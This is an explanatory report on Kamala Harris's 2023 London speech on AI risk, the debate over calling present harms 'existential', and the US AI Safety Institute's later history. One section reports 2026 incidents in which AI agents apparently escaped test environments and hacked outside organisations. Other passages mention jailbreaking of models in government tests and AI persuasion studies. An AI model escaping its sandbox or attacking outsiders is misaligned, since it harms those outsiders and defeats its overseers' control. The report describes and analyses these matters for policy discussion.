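# Kamala Harris on the Full Spectrum of AI Risks and the US AI Safety Institute

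## Harris's role in AI policy and her London speech of November 2023

Kamala Harris was Vice President from 2021 to 2025 and a leading public voice of the Biden administration on artificial intelligence. On 1 November 2023, she gave a speech of about 15 minutes at the US Embassy in London on what "AI safety" should mean. Governments were then gathering nearby for a summit on the dangers of the most powerful AI systems. Harris accepted that some of those dangers threaten all of humanity, but argued that AI safety must also cover the harm AI already does to particular people and to public life. She called the whole range "the full spectrum of AI risk". She also announced the US AI Safety Institute, a government body to test AI models.

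### Her work on AI before the speech

The administration's first major statement on AI was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights of autumn 2022, which dealt with discrimination by algorithms, data privacy and deepfakes (AI-made images or recordings of real people). Harris's own role became more visible on 4 May 2023, when she and other senior officials met four chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company Alphabet. President Biden dropped by. The White House (2023) summary of the meeting lists the main topics as openness about AI systems, ways to check that a system is safe and works, and protection against attack. Biden and Harris also told the executives that they had to reduce "both the current and potential risks" of AI, and Harris paired the two kinds of risk again in London six months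 later.

In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) wrote that companies have an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products and must obey existing laws. She connected the subject to her earlier career. As attorney general of California, she had worked to protect old people from online scams and women and girls from online harassment, and as a senator she had taken part in the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Her London speech used similar examples, including an old man, a threatened woman and a deceived public.

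On 12 July she met ten leaders of consumer, labor and civil rights groups, including the heads of the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, and AARP, which represents older Americans. According to the American Presidency Project's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023), they described scammers using AI on the elderly, a biased algorithm that denied women job interviews, and automated trackers that pushed warehouse workers to skip breaks and move too fast. Gaynor (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023*, noted that Harris spoke about racial bias, misinformation and the data from which AI systems learn. She called the choice between innovation and consumer protection a false one. CyberScoop quoted her as saying that "we should not dampen or in any way slow down innovation" that improves people's lives, on the condition that "we are not trampling on people's rights."

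That same month seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) gave the White House a set of safety promises. Eight more joined on 12 September, and the law firm Akin Gump, in *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), names them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. That made fifteen by the time of the London speech. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) sets out what they promised:

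- to test systems before release, partly through independent experts, for biological and cyber risks and for wider effects on society;
- to share information on managing risks with other companies, governments and researchers;
- to guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model;
- to make it easy for outsiders to find and report flaws;
- to develop watermarks or similar marks that let people recognise AI-generated content;
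- to publish what their systems can do, where they fall short, and which uses are inappropriate;
- to give priority to research on bias, discrimination and privacy;
- to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

A company that broke these promises faced no legal penalty. The White House itself described them as a "bridge to government action".

Part of that action came on 30 October, when Biden signed an executive order on AI at a ceremony where Harris introduced him. According to the transcript, *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris* (2023), Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, which presidents have used in wartime and during the pandemic, and said it would make companies "prove that their most powerful systems are safe". He then described a more modest duty, which requires companies to tell the government about the large systems they are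 developing and share their test results. He directed the Department of Energy to ensure that AI does not add to chemical, biological or nuclear dangers, and the Commerce Department to help develop standards for labelling AI-generated content. He also promised guidance to landlords and federal contractors on biased software, a safety program for AI in health care, and a study of AI's effect on jobs, and said that Congress still needed to act. The opening section of the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation and the displacement of workers in the same sentence as risks to national security.

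### The summit at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had called an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park for 1 and 2 November 2023. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, gave his reasons six days before Harris spoke. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, that terrorists and criminals could exploit it, and that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of it completely. He quoted a statement by hundreds of experts who ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but said that people need not lose sleep over it and that some experts think it will never happen.

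Rishi Sunak argued that a summit was needed because governments did not yet share an understanding of AI's risks and could not act together until they did. He wanted a first international statement on what the risks are and an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He also announced a British AI Safety Institute, which would study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. As stated, that range is about as wide as the one Harris later proposed.

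The summit itself focused more narrowly on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at about 150 people. GZERO Media (2023) lists among them UN Secretary-General António Guterres, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, China's vice minister of science and technology Wu Zhaohui, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Biden sent Harris in his place.

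On the first day of the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration first discusses AI already used in housing, jobs, health care and justice, and calls issues such as fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content "critically important". It then discusses risks from frontier AI, which could arise from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It describes the potential harm as "serious, even catastrophic", but does not use the word "existential".

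The Declaration covers both kinds of risk, but its signatories set themselves a program of work only on frontier AI, agreeing to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies based on it. On everyday harms, they welcome efforts under way in other forums. The discussions also leaned toward frontier AI. According to the chair's summary, participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, though some argued that AI's effects on society might also be an urgent threat to democracy and human rights. Participants disagreed about priorities but accepted that work on one kind of risk does not rule out work on the other.

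### The speech at the US Embassy

Harris spoke in central London on the afternoon of the summit's first day, to about 250 guests from business, universities, civil society and other governments. According to the White House transcript, she opened by describing a "moral, ethical, and societal duty" to protect the public from AI's harms and to give everyone a share in its benefits. She named some benefits, such as new medicines and better harvests, before turning to the harms.

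Her first two examples were cyberattacks of unprecedented scale and AI-formulated bioweapons "that could endanger the lives of millions". She said people often call these the existential threats of AI because they could endanger the existence of humanity. She did not dispute this, and said such threats "demand global action". Researchers define an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The bioweapons she described are a borderline case under that definition, since an attack could kill millions and still leave humanity able to recover.

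Harris then turned to other threats, which she said are already doing harm and "to many people, also feel existential". She asked the audience whether it is not existential for a senior when he loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, for a family when biased facial recognition puts a young father in prison, or for democracy when a flood of AI-made falsehood leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction. She named no one, though real cases lie behind such examples.

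In these questions, Harris used "existential for" to describe what a loss means to whoever suffers it, whereas the research literature uses "existential" to describe the fate of humanity. Her usage soon drew objections. Straight after the four cases, she concluded that to define AI safety "we must consider and address the full spectrum of AI ...", which she spelled out as threats to humanity as a whole and to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable. At the lectern she added "I offer that" before "we must consider", which made the definition sound more like a proposal than it had in the advance text. She said that all these dangers need managing, but did not rank them or say how a government with limited money and staff should divide its effort.

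Both of the threats to humanity that Harris described in the speech begin with people using AI as a weapon. She did not mention loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Sunak had raised that danger the week before, and the Declaration agreed on the day of the speech refers to it. Her phrase "threats to humanity as a whole" is broad enough to include loss of control, so the omission does not show that she rejected the idea. But an audience that knew the subject only from this speech would have thought that misuse was the gravest danger of AI.

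The rest of the speech was about policy. Harris wanted AI to serve "the public interest", and she listed what the administration was doing to achieve this, including the executive order, the new institute and a declaration on military AI. She called the companies' promises an initial step, because without regulation and strong oversight "some technology companies choose to prioritize profit" over their customers, their communities and democracy. She asked for legislation "that strengthens AI safety without stifling innovation", and pointed out that existing privacy and consumer protection laws already applied to AI companies. Near the end, she returned to the "false choice" she had spoken of at the July meeting.

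Reporters received the White House's explanation of the speech half an hour before Harris began. Bilbassy-Charters (2023) relayed it from an unnamed official in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*. The speech had three aims: to define AI safety and urge other countries to address the full range of risk, to set out a vision of AI in the public interest, and to present American measures as a model for the world. The official said that many voices in the debate wanted governments and companies to have "an overriding focus on the catastrophic threats", and that Harris was using her time in Britain to argue for attention to present harms as well. She had often asked "existential to whom?" when she talked about AI. The official also said that she would "re-assert US global leadership on AI".

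### Harris at Bletchley, and the question of who upstaged whom

Harris arrived at Bletchley Park shortly before noon on 2 November, the last leader to do so. Green (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*, recorded that she answered one shouted question, saying she did think the summit would make a difference, but did not answer the next, about whether AI would "exterminate us". She took part in two sessions, the first with other leaders and the second with company executives and civil society representatives as well. She said nothing in the few minutes that the press could watch. The public account of her message behind closed doors comes from a White House briefing on what she was going to say. According to the briefing, she would say that leaders must manage the full spectrum of risks, and that companies must put the wellbeing of customers, the security of communities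 and the stability of democracies before profit. The briefing described the spectrum as threats to "individuals, communities, institutions, and democracy". Humanity as a whole was no longer mentioned, though the wording is an official's and may not be hers.

Harris spoke with reporters for twenty minutes afterwards, much of that time about the war in Gaza. In *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*, Harris (2023) said that part of the American role had been "to require that there be some understanding" of the full spectrum of risks. She repeated that the definition of an existential threat may differ depending on whom it harms. Asked about the elections due in both countries in 2024, she called misinformation and disinformation one of the greatest threats to democracy and said AI makes them harder to recognise. She also believed she had helped to win civil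 society groups a place at the table. The two-day summit produced an agreement on frontier AI, under which governments would test the next generation of models before release, with the companies' support.

Some in Britain thought that Washington had drawn attention away from the summit. MacAskill and Coulter (2023), in *US Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum'*, reported for Reuters that British executives and lawmakers questioned the timing of the speech, and that Harris had invited research groups to a closed event at the embassy, which might require some guests to leave the summit early. Stickings, in *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*, described the American institute as an imitation of the one Sunak had announced a week before. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the US "definitely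 cut across the summit" and called the timing insensitive (*Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety*, 2023).

In public, the British government rejected the charge that Washington had upstaged Sunak. He told Harris at Downing Street that her speech was "incredibly significant", according to the official transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023). In a Politico interview reposted by the Tech Oversight Project (2024), he responded to the charge by saying "I think actually the opposite". A source in the technology department conceded to Reuters only that "we would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early". A British official told Bloomberg that London had known for months about the plan for an American institute and that the two governments had timed the announcement to coincide with the summit.

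That last point shows that the institute did not take Sunak by surprise, but it explains less about the speech. Bloomberg reported that Harris spoke away from the conference to get more press attention, and her side had told reporters that American leadership was part of the message.

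## The dispute over calling present harms existential

Harris's phrase "the full spectrum of AI risk" pleased many people who worked on bias, privacy and fraud, but worried some who worked on extinction risk. Much of the argument was about whether she should have called the ruin of a single life "existential".

### The case for a broad definition

Representative Sara Jacobs and Senator Ed Markey, both Democrats, praised the speech on the day Harris gave it. In a joint statement, *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2023), they welcomed her "inclusive definition of AI safety" and asked Congress for comprehensive laws on privacy, fairness and transparency. They had written to her the day before to urge the administration to keep promoting civil rights in AI policy, so the speech gave them much of what they wanted.

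That summer, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, had argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that the technical research agenda for AI safety was inadequate. They held that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions that build and use it, could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. If they are right, even someone who cares only about catastrophe has to study companies and their incentives as well as models.

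Nelson later defended the speech. She told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that safety work at universities and technology companies had always been broad, that the British had tried to narrow it to technical problems of future systems, and that Harris had restored the older meaning. Nelson gave the speech slightly too much credit when she said it covered young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and surveillance of workers, none of which Harris mentioned in London. She was also a little unfair to the British, since Sunak had given his institute a remit that included bias and misinformation.

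The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reach a similar position in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). They want people to judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without first sorting the efforts into camps. This does not make all harms equal, because an effort's merits depend partly on the size and likelihood of the harm it aims to prevent.

### The case for putting catastrophe first

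People who put catastrophe first hold that extinction differs in kind from other harms, and that society cannot learn to prevent it by trial and error. A government that discovers a faulty benefits algorithm can repair it, compensate the victims and write a better rule, but nobody could do any of that after an extinction. Those who put catastrophe first add that extinction has no existing victims to campaign against it. Jason Matheny wrote in 2007 that human survival may need deliberate policies to protect it. Andrew Critch and David Krueger quote this line in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), and also argue that AI could become an existential risk without reaching human level.

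A separate objection concerns priorities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned of extinction from AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that extinction and biased lending are different problems and need different names. He suspected that some people who study bias wanted to broaden the term to "kill anti-extinction efforts". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, said more mildly that someone worried about deepfakes should say "deepfakes".

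Albergotti compared the broad definition to asking the American workplace safety agency to also handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. He wrote that no single body has the capacity for all that, and that work against bioweapons could suffer if the public linked it with disputes over diversity. His comparison is a good argument against giving one office every task. It is a weaker argument against Harris's definition, because a government can call many things safety and still divide them among agencies, as it does with food, aircraft and medicines.

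*Kamala Harris doesn't get AI*, Colwell's article in the British magazine the *Spectator*, attacked the speech as "14 minutes of waffle". He accused Harris of retreating to civil rights, the language she knew best, when the real issue may be that the technology "might kill all of us". Most of the piece is mockery, but his one serious argument is that people already throw the elderly off health plans, spread lies and jail the innocent without AI. In his view, AI is supposed to make up for human error, and Harris spoke as though it would create errors out of nothing.

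Others thought Harris had taken the largest dangers seriously. *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, pointed out that she had said AI might endanger humanity's existence and had called for legislation. The transcript only partly supports this reading, because Harris gave cyberattacks and bioweapons two sentences and did not return to either.

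### A civil society objection

Brian J. Chen, policy director of the research group Data & Society, objected to the speech for a different reason. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), he called it smart politics to unite advocates for workers and civil rights with people who fear extinction, but he worried about the remedies that would follow. He argued that governments acting in the name of safety prefer audits, standards and reporting requirements, and leave alone the surveillance and the weakening of workers that make AI profitable.

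Chen drew a parallel with the Truman administration, which promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from mob violence. Following the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, he argued that this promise turned a demand for racial equality into a program of modernising the police, which later helped fill American prisons. The parallel is loose, and Chen offers no evidence that AI policy was already following the same course. Still, his essay shows that someone could fully share Harris's concern for present harms and reject her definition.

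### What follows from the word "existential"

Harris applied the word "existential" to one person, which is reasonable enough because a sick man who loses his health coverage may die as a result.

Harris's argument is roughly that threats to humanity's existence demand action because of how much people would lose, and that the case of the man without his health plan demands action too, because he also stands to lose nearly everything he has. Her conclusion about the man holds even without the word "existential", because severe and preventable harm to an innocent person is reason enough for a government to act.

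Calling present harms existential does not make them as grave as extinction. Extinction would kill the old man, the threatened woman, the young father and about eight billion other people, and leave nobody to recover. Harris never said that the harms were equal, but her four questions make it easy to think so.

The gravity of a harm does not settle what a government should do first. One common measure of risk multiplies the probability of an event by the loss it would cause. By that measure, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing eight billion people weighs as much as 800,000 certain deaths, far more than anyone attributes to faulty facial recognition. But nobody knows the actual probability of extinction. A government must also consider what its money can achieve. A law against sexual deepfakes is cheap and can start working within months, while nobody is sure how to make a superhuman system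 safe. A government could therefore consider extinction by far the worst outcome and still pass the deepfake law first.

The fourth example, the loss of democracy, differs from the others because it would harm a whole society. If that loss were worldwide and permanent, it would come close to what researchers mean by an existential catastrophe.

### Are the present harms real and severe?

Colwell's objection suggests a fair test, which is whether AI makes these harms worse or more common than they would otherwise be. (The same test applies to bioweapons, which people also built without AI.)

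The case closest to Harris's first example was filed two weeks after she spoke, on 14 November 2023, when the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. They alleged that it had used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off payment for elderly patients' nursing care, and that about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. That figure is weak evidence of the algorithm's overall error rate, because very few patients appeal. UnitedHealth replied that the tool does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let the claim for breach of contract go ahead, without deciding whether the algorithm was at fault. Unlike the person in Harris's example, the patients had lost payment for care, not their whole plan.

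The best evidence on the deepfake example is a survey that Rebecca Umbach and colleagues reported in 2024. Of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 percent said someone had made or shared fake sexual images of them, or threatened to. AI makes this abuse easier because an abuser no longer needs a real sexual photograph of the victim. In May 2025 the Take It Down Act made it a US federal crime to publish such images without consent or to threaten to do so.

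The case of Robert Williams resembles Harris's example of the young father. Detroit police arrested him outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two daughters, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. He spent about 30 hours in custody. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop arresting people based only on a facial recognition match. Fewer than ten such wrongful arrests were publicly known in the United States then, though police do not always disclose that they used the software. The officers were also at fault, because they acted on the match without checking it properly.

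Researchers have studied the fourth example, the harm to democracy, much more closely. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved their ratings 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had chosen the topics themselves. It moved them 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, the AI increased real donations to charity by more than three times as much as canvassers did, compared with a control group that chatted about something else.

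The advantage came mainly from volume. When the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, it only matched debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a partner was giving them false claims. That last result supports part of what Harris said about fact and fiction.

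Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested false beliefs more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, by having 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued either for or against it. They found that the AI could strengthen belief as well as weaken it. Instructing the AI to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. How effectively an AI promotes conspiracy theories therefore depends a good deal on its developer's choices.

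The effects look much smaller over weeks or months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after one openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force people to sit through an argument.

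Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and finds no evidence of such persuasion in real political life. That may be too strong, since a hidden campaign would be hard to detect, and a one-point shift could matter if a single company produced it among tens of millions of voters. None of these experiments measured how large amounts of false content affect public trust over years. But Harris spoke of people who already "cannot discern fact from fiction", and the persuasion research does not show that this has happened to the public at large. Of her four examples, this one is the least well established as a present harm.

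### Does one kind of risk crowd out the other?

Before Harris spoke, many critics of existential risk narratives had complained that talk of extinction distracts from harm already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Each person read five news items about AI's existential risks, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

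The existential headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, they lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a possible distraction effect that fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment did not replicate this result. Across all groups in that experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

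Hoes and Gilardi's findings are good evidence of how a few headlines affect readers within minutes. They are much weaker evidence about governments, which have to divide limited money and staff between risks even if people can worry about several at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same reservation and contrasts the findings with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can hide documented harms. The Bletchley summit's program of work covered only frontier AI, which gives that argument some support.

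The hypothesis also does not cover Yudkowsky's opposite fear, that attention to bias would take effort away from preventing extinction. Hoes and Gilardi did not set out to settle that question.

### Are the two kinds of risk separate?

The dispute so far rests on the assumption that present harms and existential risks are different things, which Kasirzadeh (2024) questions in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In the usual picture, which she calls "decisive", an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, kills humanity or permanently cripples it. In her "accumulative" alternative, smaller disruptions build up and weaken the institutions that would normally absorb a shock, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that seem minor individually add up to a major effect.

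Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids, states watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to manage. For instance, people who trust nothing they read will struggle to agree on how to respond to an attack.

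The theory supports a better argument than the one Harris made. If disinformation can weaken a society enough for a later shock to destroy it, then disinformation belongs in a discussion of existential risk as researchers define it. But the argument does not cover every present harm. Kasirzadeh herself says that not all social risks have existential implications. It is hard to see how one man's cancelled health plan would contribute to the fall of civilisation, so the case for helping him has to rest on the harm he suffers.

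*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom included the slow erosion of humanity's potential or core values in his 2002 list of existential risks. So a broad view of how catastrophe might come about does not require redefining "existential".

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group contain only feedback that makes the danger worse. Given how societies have responded to earlier technologies, he finds it implausible that people would watch their institutions fail without organising, striking, voting or rebelling. Detroit offers a small example of such resistance, where a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest led to new rules on police use of facial recognition. His argument makes a smooth slide into collapse seem less likely, but it does not show that resistance will succeed.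 Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause severe social conflict before any such system exists.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2023 many people set catastrophic risk aside because it seemed speculative. The editors of *Nature* urged readers that June to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a *Washington Post* article called the risk purely hypothetical. The philosopher Huw Price replies in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. On that principle, critics needed to show that the chance of catastrophe was tiny, not just that nothing had happened yet.

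Later, in the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked other organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

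In these incidents, AI systems left the limits their developers had set and attacked outsiders. This is an early step in many of the scenarios that critics had dismissed as thought experiments, and after 2026 it is no longer accurate to call it hypothetical. The incidents are still far from extinction, and they do not show that people were unable to stop the systems, which is part of what loss of control means. How far this step is from a catastrophe remains a matter of judgement.

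They also fit badly into the division Harris used in London. She contrasted cyberattacks, as a threat to humanity, with threats "currently causing harm", but these cyberattacks had already harmed particular organisations. The breaches also came from the developers' own tests, whereas the AI-enabled attacks in her speech sounded like the work of malicious people.

The European Commission asked both companies for information in October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the request as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI Act. By early December, Stanciuc reports, the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. The Act exempts research, however, and some legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing.

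## The US AI Safety Institute and the other measures she announced

Harris devoted one sentence of her London speech to the institute, promising "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". According to the White House fact sheet for her trip, the institute would also evaluate dangerous capabilities and carry out red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It would write technical guidance for regulators on watermarking, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy. On paper, its remit was about as broad as the speech's definition of AI safety.

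The other measures covered areas that the institute, as a testing body, could not. Draft rules would require federal agencies to check the AI they use, a declaration would set norms for military use of AI, and ten foundations would fund work outside government.

### What a body inside NIST can do

The Commerce Department placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards but does not regulate. NIST cannot fine a company, demand its documents or stop it from releasing a model. Its standards can become binding when others adopt them, for example when a regulator copies one into a rule or a buyer writes one into a contract.

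Measurement alone can still matter. In 2019 NIST tested 189 facial recognition algorithms and found that many produced false matches for Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as for white faces. NIST had no power to ban the algorithms, but critics of police use of the software now had an official figure to cite.

No statute created the institute. Congress had told NIST to work on AI in a 2020 law, and in March 2024 it allowed up to $10 million for the new body, but it passed none of the bills that would have given the institute a legal mandate. The institute outlived Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded on his first day back in office, because the order had not created it. But the lack of a legal mandate meant that a commerce secretary could change its name and purpose without asking Congress.

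### The first year of testing

Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy, became director in February 2024. That month the institute launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups to help it write guidance. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, joined as head of AI safety in the spring.

The institute had to ask developers for access to unreleased models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not require anyone to publish the results and did not include the other leading developers.

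In December 2024, the institute published results from testing OpenAI's model o1 jointly with its British counterpart. The two institutes tested hacking, biology, and software and AI development. For hacking, the US institute compared o1 with earlier models on 40 publicly available security challenges. o1 solved 45 percent of them, including three cryptography problems that none of the others had solved, while the best of the others solved 35 percent. In the other two areas, o1 did roughly as well as the best earlier models.

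This kind of comparison shows how much a new model adds to what hackers could already get, but not how much damage they could do with it. The testers called their findings preliminary because they had limited time. The report appeared about two weeks after OpenAI released o1, so it could warn the public but not delay the release. A month earlier, in a similar test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US testers had used publicly known tricks to get past the model's safeguards in most cases.

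Neither test dealt with discrimination or privacy. In November 2024, NIST did publish a report on watermarking and other ways to trace AI-made content, so the wider part of the remit received some attention.

That same month the institute hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar bodies, which governments had agreed in Seoul in May to form. Its members included Britain, the European Union, Japan, Canada and Kenya. American interest declined under Trump, whose administration dropped plans to send institute staff to the Paris AI summit of February 2025. In December 2025 the network removed "safety" from its name, and Britain became its coordinator.

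### The change of name and purpose

Kelly left in February 2025. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the title of his statement calls "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", but also said the center would keep AI systems secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025) found this somewhat contradictory, and saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

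MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That is fair for the testing of dangerous capabilities but wrong for the rest of the 2023 remit. According to a summary at the time by SSTI, an American organisation that follows technology policy, the center's new tasks made it industry's main contact in government for testing and research. Those tasks no longer included algorithmic discrimination or privacy. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan also recommended that NIST remove misinformation and diversity from its AI Risk Management Framework, the guide that Harris's institute was supposed to put into practice.

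The center's best-known report under its new name, published in September 2025, evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When the center used a common technique for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The center also counted how often the models repeated misleading claims of the Chinese Communist Party, so it still studied false information, but as a question of foreign influence.

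The name has since changed again. In September 2026 Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and by October the body was called CAISSI. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page covers:

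- voluntary standards and guidance on security;
- voluntary agreements with developers, and unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
- assessments of foreign systems, including a search for backdoors;
- work with the military, the intelligence agencies and other departments on methods of evaluation;
- resistance to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

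The center has little money for this. The think tank Institute for Progress puts the center's funding for the 2026 budget year at about $15 million, of which $5 million is half of a two-year loan. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027, roughly what the think tank believes a minimal version of the center would need. The center would need about $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan assigns it. Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress in January 2026 that the center could use more resources, according to FedScoop (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff.

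It has also lost much of its independence. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments, though the halt cannot have covered everything, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in the middle of that month. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House to answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that staff were answering to the White House and the center still had no permanent leader.

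An agency whose findings can embarrass a government or a company needs some independence from both. A bill that the House science committee took up in June 2026 would write the center into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The draft text (House Science Committee, 2026) also provides for a study of whether to move the center elsewhere in the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency.

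### The federal framework of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the administration reconsidered its hands-off approach. Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary system for testing models before release. Officials would develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in its section on testing authorises compulsory licensing.

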